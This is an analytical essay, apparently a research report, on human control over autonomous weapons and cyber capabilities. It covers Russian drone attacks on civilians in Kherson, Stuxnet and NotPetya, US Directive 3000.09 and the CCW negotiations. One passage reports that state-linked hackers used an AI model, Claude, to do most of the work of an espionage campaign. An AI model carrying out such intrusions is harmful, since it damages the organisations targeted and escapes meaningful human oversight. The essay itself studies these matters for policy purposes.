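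The pilots mostly used modified commercial camera drones, which can hover over a person, drop an explosive and fly back for another. The Commission interviewed 91 people and examined more than 300 videos, 124 of which it matched to exact locations. It also traced and interviewed people who appeared in the videos. Russian channels on the messaging app Telegram had published the footage, which could only have come from the drones' cameras, so the investigators could see what the pilots had seen.

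Most of the attacks took place in daylight. In September 2024, a 23-year-old woman cycling towards the centre of Kherson noticed a drone following her. She tried to get away, but it dropped an explosive that injured her leg. In January 2025, a 33-year-old man hid from a drone under a tree. The drone stopped above him and dropped an explosive. He jumped aside just before it fell, but it still wounded his leg in five places.

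Operators who can choose the moment of a strike can use that control to increase harm or to limit it. Some pilots waited until a car had stopped and the passengers had opened the doors before dropping the explosive, which probably made the blast deadlier. The American team in Kabul also waited for a car to stop, but did so to protect bystanders.

Soldiers sometimes travel in civilian cars near a front line, but the Commission found no soldiers or military equipment at the time and place of the attacks it investigated. The Telegram posts also make it hard to believe that the pilots made honest mistakes. They declared that "any transport in the red zone is a legitimate target", and one map coloured about 45 square kilometres red. As the ICRC explains in its paper on autonomous weapons, IHL doesn't allow attackers to classify objects as military in such a sweeping way, except to some extent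 for objects such as tanks. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to presume, if there is doubt, that objects normally used by civilians are civilian. A pilot who attacks everything that moves in a zone is using a less selective target profile than a machine programmed to detect trucks.

The footage is strong evidence about the attacks it shows, but the channels chose which videos to publish, so it can't establish what share of all Russian drone attacks in the area were aimed at civilians.

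### The toll and the legal findings

According to Ukraine's prosecutor general, drones killed 146 civilians and injured 1,405 in two districts of the region between June 2024 and 10 March 2025. In October 2025, a further report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2025) extended its findings from 100 kilometres of the river front to more than 300, across three regions. Local authorities in those regions counted over 200 civilians killed and over 2,000 injured since July 2024. All these totals come from Ukrainian authorities, but the Commission's own interviews and videos support the pattern of attacks.

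The October report also describes how several drones worked together to attack houses. One would break a hole in the roof, a second would drop an explosive through it to start a fire, and others would hover nearby to keep people from putting the fire out. The head of an ambulance service said drones had hit most of its vehicles. One ambulance came back from repair in July 2025 and ran for 12 days before a drone hit it again.

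The Commission concluded that Russian forces had committed the war crime of intentionally directing attacks against civilians. It also found that they had committed murder as a crime against humanity, because the attacks were widespread and systematic and followed an organised policy. It held that the main purpose of the attacks was to spread terror, and that publishing videos of the victims was itself a war crime, an outrage upon personal dignity. In May 2025 it wrote that the attacks might also amount to forcible transfer, or driving people from their homes. By October it had enough evidence to conclude that they did. The Commission can't convict anyone, but it has identified individual pilots, units and commanders.

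The attacks on civilians were deliberate, so none of these conclusions depends on whether the pilots took feasible precautions. Due diligence is more relevant to the pilots' superiors. The units belonged to the army's "Dnepr" Group of Forces, whose commander briefed the Russian defence minister in July 2025 on a system that let the group use drones under a single plan and "keep track of their usage". With such a system, and with its units' videos on public channels, the command can hardly say that it had no means of knowing about the attacks. The Commission found no sign that the Russian authorities had done anything to prevent or stop them.

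### Russia's response and the attacks since

Russia does not recognise the Commission and answered none of its questions about the drones. By March 2026, it had left 39 written requests on all subjects unanswered, according to the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine (2026). Russian authorities have accused Ukraine of similar drone attacks on civilians in occupied areas. The Commission tried to investigate, but it had no access to the territory, feared for the safety of witnesses and received no replies from Russia. The people it interviewed had left those areas and had not seen such attacks themselves. The Commission therefore reached no conclusion about the allegations.

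The drone attacks have continued, though the Commission's newest report deals with other subjects (United Nations in Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026)). RFE/RL's *Ukrainians In Kherson 'Hunted' Daily By Russian Drones* mentions a garbage truck and a mechanic cycling to work among recent targets. On 26 November, a Ukrainian news site reported that a Russian channel had published a video of an attack on a civilian and called for destroying vehicles, humanitarian aid and shops (Главком's *Росіяни влаштували нове «дронове сафарі» на Херсонщині* (2026)).

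The number of attacks also seems to have grown. The regional governor counted about 3,300 drone attacks in 30 days in the summer of 2024, or about 770 a week. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine’s Kherson Oblast*, quotes him as saying there were up to 6,500 a week. Because this compares a maximum with an earlier average, the real increase is probably smaller than eightfold.

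Some of these drones are now controlled through fibre-optic cables. Радіо Свобода's *Російські дрони на оптоволокні «кошмарять населення» в Херсоні* reports that, according to local authorities, Russian drones of this kind are terrorising people in Kherson. The cable would let a careful pilot spare a passer-by, but it also lets these pilots chase people through streets where a jammer might have protected them.

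A five-day ceasefire in the autumn of 2026 suggests that commanders could stop the attacks when they chose to. From 27 October to 1 November, the two sides held their fire in the region so that civilians could leave the occupied town of Oleshky. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) documented no civilian casualties from attacks in the region during the ceasefire, only casualties from mines. The drones then returned, according to *What Russia's military buildup during Oleshky ceasefire could mean for Kherson Oblast* (Hodunova, 2026). The pilots and their equipment were presumably much the same throughout, while their orders changed. The evidence is limited, because the ceasefire was short and also covered artillery.

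### Control by someone who means to do harm

The invented calculation near the beginning took for granted that the supervisor would want to stop strikes on wrong targets. Kherson requires a further factor:

wrong targets × share visible × share noticed × share with time to act × share the supervisor is willing to stop

In the published videos, the civilians were plainly visible, and the pilots followed them and usually had time to turn away. If the last share is zero, the product is zero, however high the others are. A sharper camera or an unjammable link would then save no one and would make the pilot more effective at killing.

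A drone that found its own targets would be safer for civilians if it attacked only tanks, but the commanders who allowed these attacks would also decide what it searched for, and they could set it to attack any vehicle. Crimes would also be harder to prove. The Commission inferred intent from what the pilots could see and what they did next. If a drone had found the cyclist by itself, no pilot would have seen her beforehand, and the army could have called the attack a malfunction.

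Recordings from the drones could also help an army that does mean to obey the law, since some of its pilots may not share that aim. An officer from outside the unit could watch a random sample of strike videos each week, which would take a few hours. If the officer saw a drone following a cyclist, they could ground the pilot before the next flight.

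## Autonomous cyber operations and the example of Stuxnet

The people who wrote Stuxnet, a program that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, gave up control of it for months because the computers inside the plant had no outside connection. By comparison, a drone pilot in Ukraine who locks on to a truck and then loses the link gives up control for about 20 seconds.

### Why software is hard to supervise

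Lawyers call programs like Stuxnet *autonomous cyber capabilities*. These programs run without real-time human control, but people set their goals. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, describes autonomy as a form of control that people exercise before they activate the software.

Some of these programs follow fixed rules, as a firewall does when it blocks unwanted traffic. Others adapt to what they find. Mayhem, which won a 2016 contest organised by the American military research agency DARPA, repaired flaws in its own software, exploited flaws in its rivals' software and chose which flaws to deal with first, all without human help.

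A program can act thousands of times in the second or two that a person needs to read an alert. The amount of data is just as much of a problem. If a network records 10,000 events a second and an analyst can read one a second, the analyst can read only one event in 10,000. Other software has to pick out the events worth reading, and the analyst won't see any that it misses.

Military and civilian users also share much of the infrastructure. An army's messages may pass through a commercial server that holds a hospital's records, and an operator who sees only the server's address can't tell that the records are there. The operator may also have far more to watch than with a drone, because software can run as copies on many systems at once, as Haataja points out.

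### The limits built into Stuxnet

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has acknowledged responsibility. Somebody had to carry it into the plant, probably on a USB drive. It then spread from machine to machine until it reached the ones that controlled the centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. It changed the centrifuges' speed and damaged about 1,000 of them.

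Stuxnet's developers set limits on it in advance. It looked for particular Siemens control software connected to equipment arranged as it was at Natanz. On any other computer it could copy itself, but it did not interfere with the machinery. Very few plants in the world could have matched this target profile, so it was much narrower than a profile based on the shape of a truck or the signal of a type of radar. Stuxnet was also programmed to stop working after 24 June 2012.

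The plant's operators had real-time control of the centrifuges and could have shut them down at any time, but they saw no reason to because Stuxnet made their screens show normal readings. They needed independent information, such as readings from a separate gauge on the centrifuges.

### Stuxnet in an imagined war

Stuxnet was not part of an acknowledged armed conflict, so applying IHL to it requires assuming one. If those responsible for it had been at war with Iran in 2009, the physical damage to 1,000 centrifuges would have been enough to make the operation an attack, and they would have had to take the precautions in Article 57.

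Stuxnet's planners would first have had to establish that the Natanz plant was a military objective. That depends on whether the plant contributed effectively to Iran's military action, and Iran has always maintained that its enrichment programme is peaceful. Software that reliably finds the intended centrifuges can't correct a mistake about what they are for. Similarly, the missiles at Minab hit the building the planners had chosen, but the planners were mistaken about what it was.

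If the plant was a lawful target, the rest of the case for Stuxnet's legality is fairly strong. The equipment stayed in one place, and few civilians had any reason to be near it. The planners would have had to consider the workers and the toxic uranium gas inside the centrifuges, but bombing the hall would almost certainly have been more dangerous to the workers and the neighbourhood. Stroppa's 2026 article on due diligence concludes from public information that Stuxnet would probably have complied with the rules on distinction and proportionality, and that its built-in limits were probably what the rule on precautions would have required.

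The expiry date is the weakest of these limits. It came about three years after the attack began, and the judgement made at launch had to remain valid throughout. If the imagined war had ended after six months, the program would have kept breaking centrifuges in peacetime, and nobody could have reached the copies inside the plant to stop them. An expiry date six months after launch would have reduced this danger, but the software might then have expired before anyone carried it into the plant.

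### The computers outside Natanz

Stuxnet spread beyond the plant. By late September 2010 the security company Symantec estimated that the program had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Siemens said that some of its industrial customers had found Stuxnet on their systems, but that it had not disrupted their plants.

Stuxnet's limits confined the physical damage, as far as anyone knows, but they did not stop the software from spreading. The Tallinn Manual does not count inconvenience or irritation as civilian harm, so most of the infections would carry little weight in a proportionality assessment. Companies still had to spend time and money removing the program.

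Stuxnet's spread is more worrying as evidence about risk. Suppose each copy has a one in a million chance of wrongly attacking the machinery around it. If errors are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* copies does so is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*, which is 0.01% for 100 copies and almost 10% for 100,000. In practice the errors would not be independent, because all the copies contain the same code. A flaw in how that code identifies its target would probably do nothing in most places but damage every plant that happened to have similar equipment.

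*The New York Times* reported in 2012 that Stuxnet's developers had not meant it to leave Natanz and blamed an error in an update for its escape. If so, they misjudged how their own software would behave, and their confidence in its other limits also deserves some suspicion.

A supervisor probably would not have helped much. The attackers could use their servers to send commands to infected computers on the internet, so they might have slowed the spread among those machines. But they could not watch the attack itself, and security companies redirected the servers' traffic after Stuxnet was discovered. A strict cap on the number of copies would have been a better safeguard, though it might have kept Stuxnet from reaching the plant.

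NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017, shows how much Stuxnet's limits mattered. It entered through an update to Ukrainian accounting software, spread between computers by itself, and made their data unusable regardless of who owned them. It hit shipping and drug companies far from Ukraine. The White House blamed the Russian military and put the damage at billions of dollars. Russia denies responsibility. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021), a collection of essays, Jensen cites the White House statement and uses NotPetya as an example of an indiscriminate tool and Stuxnet as an example of a carefully tailored one. Neither program had a person steering it on the machines it damaged, and the difference in civilian harm came from what their developers had built into them.

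Stuxnet's spread therefore shows that the limits set in advance did not contain the whole operation, but it does not refute the view that such limits can be enough for the attack on the centrifuges.

### How much control Stroppa would require

In Stroppa's 2026 article, the degree of control required depends on three features:

| | Less control needed | More control needed |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Follows fixed rules | Learns and adapts |
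| Attack | Planned, against a validated target | Reacts to an incoming attack |
| Environment | Static and predictable | Complex and changing |

Software that learns needs continuous oversight because its behaviour may change after launch. A person must be able to suspend or cancel the attack. In a planned attack, a person must recheck the target if doubt arises, update the proportionality assessment and stop the attack if necessary. A reactive attack requires human control "at all times" because nobody has assessed the target beforehand.

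Stroppa considers real-time control unnecessary only in a narrow case. The target must be a validated military one that is cut off from civilian systems, in surroundings that do not change, and easy to identify from technical data. The attacker must be able to rule out civilian harm with certainty. The software must be predictable, reliable and explainable, and must abort when in doubt.

Some lawyers cited by Stroppa think Stuxnet would have fitted this exception. They seem right about the target, which had no internet connection, but not about the route to it, which ran through thousands of civilian computers. If the exception's conditions apply to the whole operation, Stuxnet does not meet them. The demand for certainty is also stricter than Article 57, which requires only what is feasible.

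The table does not show how to weigh the features when they support different conclusions. A program with one fixed rule, "disable any machine that attacks us", behaves predictably, but its effects are hard to predict because the enemy chooses which machine to attack from and may choose one in a hospital. In this example, the reactive nature of the attack should probably count for more than the simplicity of the software.

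### Striking back when there is no time

Stroppa asks for the most human control in reactive defence, where people have the least time to exercise it. Suppose an intruder's program infects one computer, and the number infected then doubles every 10 seconds. If a defender takes two minutes to read the alert, understand it and respond, 4,096 computers will be infected by then, compared with two if software responds after 10 seconds.

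Stroppa acknowledges the problem of speed but still considers human control essential. However, Stroppa also counts control as due diligence only if it effectively reduces the risk, and an operator who can't act in time doesn't reduce it. Putting such an operator beside the system would satisfy the words "at all times" without protecting anyone.

The best reply is that the defence and the counterattack don't have to happen at the same speed. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations*, an earlier paper, distinguishes passive defence, which stays within the defended network, from active defence, which reaches outside it, for example by "hacking back" at the source of an attack. In the example, software could cut off the two infected computers after 10 seconds without touching anyone else's. A person could then take an hour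 to decide whether to strike the source, and the delay would usually do little harm because the network would already be safe. A NATO research group proposed something similar for aircraft, with software that would remove hostile programs from a drone that had lost contact with its operators, acting only on board the drone.

Another option is to let the software respond outside the network but limit the effects, for example by blocking traffic from the source for ten minutes. Blocking the wrong source by mistake would do much less damage than wiping its data, though ten minutes without a connection could still be dangerous for an ambulance service.

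An army could also approve certain targets in advance, such as a server that only the enemy's hackers use, and allow automatic strikes on those alone. This would make a reactive attack more like a planned one. The army would need to recheck the approved targets often, because a server can change hands much faster than a building.

Without such a list, the software has to work out whom to hit. Attackers often route their traffic through other people's machines, and an enemy who knew that a state struck back automatically could route an attack through a hospital to provoke a strike on the hospital. The earlier paper, which deals with peacetime, concluded that software could not yet establish which state was responsible for an attack or judge a proportionate reply. AI has improved a great deal since then, but the decisive evidence may be an intercepted phone call or an informant's report, which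 faster analysis of network traffic won't supply. Haataja warns that two automatic systems could retaliate against each other and escalate the conflict at machine speed.

The remaining hard case is an attack that is shutting down a power grid the defenders can't isolate, when disabling the attacker's server may be the only way to stop it in time. If people had verified that server beforehand and no safer defence was practicable, an automatic strike could be lawful under Article 57, even though Stroppa's scheme calls for human control throughout. The defenders would have to explain why they had not prepared a way to isolate the grid.

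### Margulies on precautions before and after the seconds that matter

Peter Margulies, an American law professor, begins with this kind of emergency in another chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's collection. He argues that if the law makes victims wait, it rewards whoever attacks first. He therefore accepts that software must sometimes respond by itself, and proposes four precautions for people to take before and afterwards.

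*Reconnaissance* means mapping the adversary's network before any attack. Margulies considers this a duty wherever it is feasible, even if it requires spying. In one example, the state of Arcadia has hidden software in the networks of its rival, Pacifica. When Pacifica attacks, the software identifies the source of the attack and responds. Without that preparation, Arcadia might have blamed a third country, Ruritania.

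*Coordination* means having several different systems check one another. Margulies contrasts this with the Boeing 737 Max, in which a faulty warning from a single sensor could push the nose down, a flaw that led to two crashes. *Repairs* means helping to fix damage to bystanders, for example by giving a third country a software patch. *Review* means studying each operation to find out why the software made mistakes, with enough independence from the chain of command to make the findings credible.

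Much of the chapter concerns self-defence and peacetime countermeasures, where Margulies would give states that take these precautions some leeway in how strongly they respond. The chapter presents parts of this as still-developing law. For armed conflict, however, Margulies says that taking the four measures would satisfy the rule on precautions.

That goes too far. Reconnaissance can reduce the number of wrong targets, but a network map goes out of date, as the American target database did. Coordination helps only if the systems make different mistakes, and systems trained on the same data may well make the same ones. Margulies would also let a promised patch reduce the civilian harm that counts in the proportionality assessment. This is reasonable for a shop that loses its website for an hour, but a patch can't help a patient who died when the hospital's computers failed. Margulies concedes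 that repairs are the least practicable of the four and the furthest from existing law. A mistake by Arcadia's hidden software, which can both watch and attack, could also start the fighting.

Jensen holds that Article 57 does not require a human to do the legal analysis, and relies on legal review of the weapon before use to ensure that the software can do it. Margulies considers that review too easy to pass, because a weapon passes if it has any lawful use, and wants armies to learn from what the software did. Both accept attacks without a supervisor, but Margulies expects people to do much more work before and after an attack.

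Jensen also gives a cyber example, taken from the Tallinn Manual, in which a person does keep watch. The attackers have mapped the network and are waiting for permission while an operator monitors it, and the operator must report any important change to the commander as soon as possible. This is easy before launch, because nothing is happening at machine speed yet. Stuxnet's creators could likewise have checked their intelligence on the plant one last time before releasing the program.

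### Whether anyone has used such software in war

Stroppa's 2026 article states that there are no public reports of autonomous cyber capabilities in armed conflict. Jensen wrote in 2021 that there was no public record of fully autonomous cyber tools in use. News since 2025 makes both statements look less certain.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers whom it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to spy on about 30 organisations. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, but people kept some control, stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. This was espionage outside an armed conflict. A year later, Google's threat researchers described what they called the first fully automated AI cyberattack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The tools were fast but left obvious traces.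 The hackers spoke Russian, but this does not show that they worked for Russia or that the attack was part of the war in Ukraine.

Documents described in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) show that the American military is trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack its adversaries, but not that it has used them. *How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports that state-backed hackers are waging war with new speed and scale, though a hacker who works faster with AI may still approve every step. In July 2026, the ICRC told a United Nations meeting that states and other groups increasingly use cyber capabilities in armed conflicts (CADE, *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*, 2026). None of these reports identifies an attack in an armed conflict that an AI agent carried out without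 real-time human control.

NotPetya is a better counterexample, and it predates both statements. Stroppa's definition covers software with fixed rules as well as AI, and the article treats Stuxnet as an example. Like Stuxnet, NotPetya spread and did its damage without real-time control, and there was already an armed conflict in eastern Ukraine when it was released in 2017. If the White House was right about who launched it and why, an autonomous cyber capability has been used in a war, with almost none of Stuxnet's limits. The statement that no such use is public holds only for software that relies on AI.

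Even in that form, the claim is weak evidence of what states have done in secret, because the commands that a victim sees on its computers can look the same whether a person typed them or a program generated them.

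## US policy, weapons reviews and the Geneva negotiations

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, would not have covered Stuxnet because it exempts cyber capabilities. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It is an internal order, which the Pentagon can rewrite. The central requirement of the current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023), is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow the people in charge to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

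Governments negotiating in Geneva have argued for more than ten years over similar phrases, all of which give people some role in an attack. The wording matters to civilians mainly if it rules out a supervisor who has a screen and an abort button but hardly ever stops a bad strike.

### What the directive asks of designers, testers and trainers

The directive requires that weapons allow people to exercise judgement, but not that anyone watch a particular attack. In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, the United States explained that the phrase means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, rather than manual control of it. The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation.

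The more specific design rules require a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator before continuing. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

Testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. After software changes, they must check that critical safety features still work. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgement, and must review that training periodically so that operators know the weapon's limits.

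The directive comes closest to requiring effective control just before the armed forces start using a new autonomous weapon, when two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the weapon's controls, procedures and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgement. A good demonstration would count how many planted errors ordinary operators catch, but testers could satisfy the wording by showing that a trained person can read the display and that the abort button works. The directive sets no minimum time for intervention, no share of errors that operators must catch and no limit on how many weapons one person may supervise. Its glossary does not define "appropriate levels", and Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, criticised the directive for leaving the phrase unclear.

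The directive's rule about system status also does not cover all the information a crew may need. The Patriot's software was applying its criteria as written when it classified a British Tornado as a missile, so an accurate status display would not have warned the crew. The crew needed information about the aircraft from another source, which the directive does not require the display to provide.

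This vagueness is defensible because a ship under missile attack and a drone searching for trucks near a town need very different levels of supervision. A single minimum window would be too long for the ship or too short for the drone. But the Pentagon could keep the flexible standard and still require each programme to state what level it considers appropriate and show that real operators achieve it.

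### Weapons and mistakes that escape the strictest review

Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before use. Many weapons don't need this senior review. If American forces used the weapons and software from the earlier cases today, the directive would treat them roughly as follows:

| Weapon or software | Treatment under the directive |
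|---|---|
| Bomb that its crew steers by hand, as at Grdelica | Not covered |
| Drone that locks on to a truck its pilot has chosen | Covered, no senior review |
| Supervised defence of a base or crewed ship against missiles | Covered, no senior review |
| Drone that searches for trucks by itself | Covered, senior review |
| Software that only proposes targets | Probably not covered |
| Program like Stuxnet | Not covered |

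Weapons that skip the senior review must still meet the directive's rules on design, testing and training. The Pentagon can also argue that it has decades of experience with supervised air defences, though that experience includes the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. According to Breaking Defense, no weapon had needed the senior review by 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

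The directive's definition of a mistake also has a gap. Its safeguards are meant to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This covers a drone that drifts off course and hits a bus, but it fits the strike on the school in Minab badly, because the officers meant to hit that building and were wrong about what it was. The definition also includes unacceptable collateral damage, so a lawyer could argue that the children's deaths count. But checking only whether a weapon follows its commander's intentions will not reveal an error in the target list.

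CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a broader definition that would treat a kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon adopted this definition, software such as Maven might have to go through the same tests as the missile at the end of the sequence.

### The revision ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. By early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version.

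Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that a Pentagon memo on AI in January had "apparently removed" the human judgement requirement. The directive itself seems to still be in force, since the White House ordered an update to it. But the January memo made faster adoption of AI a priority, and the June memorandum calls for eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

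The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is stronger than the directive's phrase in one respect, because someone who can't see what a weapon is doing can't monitor it. But the definition doesn't require the correction to come before impact. An army that studies each strike afterwards and adjusts the software for the next one could claim to meet it. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI within 120 days, and these could include tests of how well operators catch errors.

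A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, warning that a hurried revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. He asked whether the Pentagon group responsible for autonomous warfare had any staff assigned to analyse civilian harm while weapons are still being developed and tested.

Congress may write its own rule on autonomous weapons. On 10 June the Senate's armed services committee approved provisions on them as part of the annual defence bill, and Liang (2026) reports that these largely follow language from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The text Coons published (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require human operators to "retain the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" and to have a way to deactivate systems that behave unlawfully or in unintended ways. The 2023 directive includes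 similar abilities among its ethical principles for AI, but it doesn't specify that a person must have them, so software that shuts itself down might satisfy it. An operator who sees only the machine's own label can detect very little, so the senators' wording comes closer to requiring effective control. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

### From "meaningful human control" to "control and human judgment"

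The term *meaningful human control* comes from Article 36, a British disarmament group named after the treaty provision on reviewing new weapons. The group proposed it in 2013 and later explained the two ideas behind it. The first is that a machine should not use force without any human control. The second is that it is not enough for a person to press a button when a computer signals, without understanding what is going on, so the term was meant from the start to exclude nominal control.

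In 2016 the group said that meaningful control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for users about the target and its surroundings, people who can judge and intervene in time, and someone who is accountable. The information requirement corresponds to the share of errors a supervisor can see in the hypothetical calculation near the beginning, and the timing requirement corresponds to the share the supervisor has time to act on.

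American officials preferred the term "judgment" to "control". A commander who sets tight limits on a drone before launch has exercised judgment, but if nobody can recall the drone, nobody controls it in flight.

The governments discuss these issues in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a text. From 2024 it worked on a draft by its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, which combined the two terms in the phrase *context-appropriate human judgement and control*. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on Autonomous Weapons Digs into Details of Elements* (2025) reports that delegations were still debating what the phrase meant in September 2025.

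The term "context-appropriate" could require an army to supervise a drone more closely over a shopping street than over open sea, but a government could also use it to argue that no supervision is appropriate in a fast-moving battle. Which reading prevails depends on whether the text states what control is meant to achieve.

The definition of the weapons also matters. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The ICRC's definition requires only that the weapon select and strike a target. Under the *Rolling text*, a state could try to exclude a simple weapon that reacts to a radar signal by arguing that matching a signal does not count as identifying a target.

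The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. According to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries supported it. In den Bosch summarised the report for diplomats the following week, as recorded in the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. He said the text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and specifies how people exercise them. He said it also contains measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances.

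Tying control to compliance is a step towards requiring effective control, because a supervisor who always follows the machine does nothing to ensure compliance. But some governments have already limited what they accept. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. The first point is an interpretation of existing law, on which the ICRC and the United States have long disagreed. The second seems fair, since even the ICRC accepts, under certain conditions, some weapons that nobody can monitor.

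Austria was disappointed with the outcome. Its delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. He still considered the text a solid basis for negotiating a treaty.

### What the Review Conference decided

The convention's member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. On 21 November they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, according to Jurist. They will decide only after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Switzerland, which presided, called the decision a "significant step forward".

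The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia held that existing law already covers these weapons, and it raised procedural objections. Its delegate had told the September meeting that Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans, and that autonomous weapons could bring large humanitarian benefits. He called human control an important element in ensuring compliance, but said its forms and methods "should be left up to states to decide". China supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

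European governments were divided over a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the push for a binding protocol with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Austria had warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would solve nothing. Britain welcomed the September report and wanted a new mandate that would preserve the consensus, but its statement did not call for a treaty. Türkiye opposed using the group's work as the basis for a treaty. In 2022, several others, including France and Germany, had proposed a compromise that would ban weapons operating wholly outside human control and regulate the rest.

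Support for negotiations has grown, but the published counts measure different things. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate based on the chair's draft. By August 2026 the number was over 70, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups. During the November conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, a looser criterion.

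Under the consensus rule, 98 states can't outvote two. The 98 could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s, but it would bind only the states that joined. The UN General Assembly has also taken up the subject in resolution 80/57, where it reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with IHL and recognised that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

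For now, the November decision does not change anyone's legal duties, but even a voluntary text could affect how lawyers judge due diligence. If governments agreed that supervisors need enough time and information to intervene, an army that gave them four seconds and a marked square would have more trouble claiming that nobody could have expected better. If the text merely repeated the word "appropriate", such an army could cite it in its defense.

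### The ICRC's limits and a default of strict control

In the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued during the conference, the organisation was still urging states to preserve "meaningful human control". Since 2021 it has recommended a treaty with two bans and a set of limits. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and it would ban autonomous weapons that target people. For the rest, it proposes restricting:

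- the targets, to objects that are military by nature
- the area, duration and scale of use
- the situations, for example to places without civilians
- the way people and machines work together, so that a person can supervise effectively and intervene in time

Most of these limits protect civilians even if the supervisor is tired, distracted or cut off. A drone that can attack only radars in an empty area for ten minutes has few chances to kill a civilian. The last limit explicitly requires effective supervision, so an operator who has no time to act would not satisfy it.

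Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), propose that the level of control should vary with the weapon and its use. They borrow a scale of five levels from the computer scientist Noel Sharkey:

| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Chooses among targets that software suggests |
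| 3 | Approves a target that software has selected |
| 4 | Has a limited time to veto the attack |
| 5 | Plays no part after activation |

Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that human control should catch failures before they become unlawful attacks, ensure that someone can be held criminally responsible, and leave life-and-death decisions to moral agents. Because nobody can fully predict how autonomous weapons will behave, Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the stricter levels of control by default. An army could use a lower level only for exceptions that states had listed in an international agreement, after concluding that the lower level still served all three purposes. A system that shoots down incoming missiles is an obvious candidate for an exception.

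The two proposals differ somewhat on the invented drone from the beginning, which searches for a radar beside a country road. Under the ICRC's limits, the radar is an acceptable kind of target, and the army has already restricted the area and time. But the road is open, so the army would have to close it or keep effective watch over it. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's default, the drone could not choose the radar unless states had listed such attacks as an exception. Their rule is more cautious about unfamiliar weapons, but it requires states to agree on each exception, which the ICRC's proposal does not. The November conference gives little reason to expect states to agree on a list quickly.

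Neither a high level on the scale nor a veto shows that control is effective. Officers who spent 20 seconds on a name from Lavender were formally at level 3, one step above a ship's captain with a veto, but their check could hardly catch an error. A further problem is that Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding a person made performance worse in tasks where the machine outperformed the person. Amoroso and Tamburrini can answer the Lavender example by saying that such a check doesn't serve the purpose of catching failures, but somebody then has to find out whether a given arrangement does.

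### Testing control in a legal review

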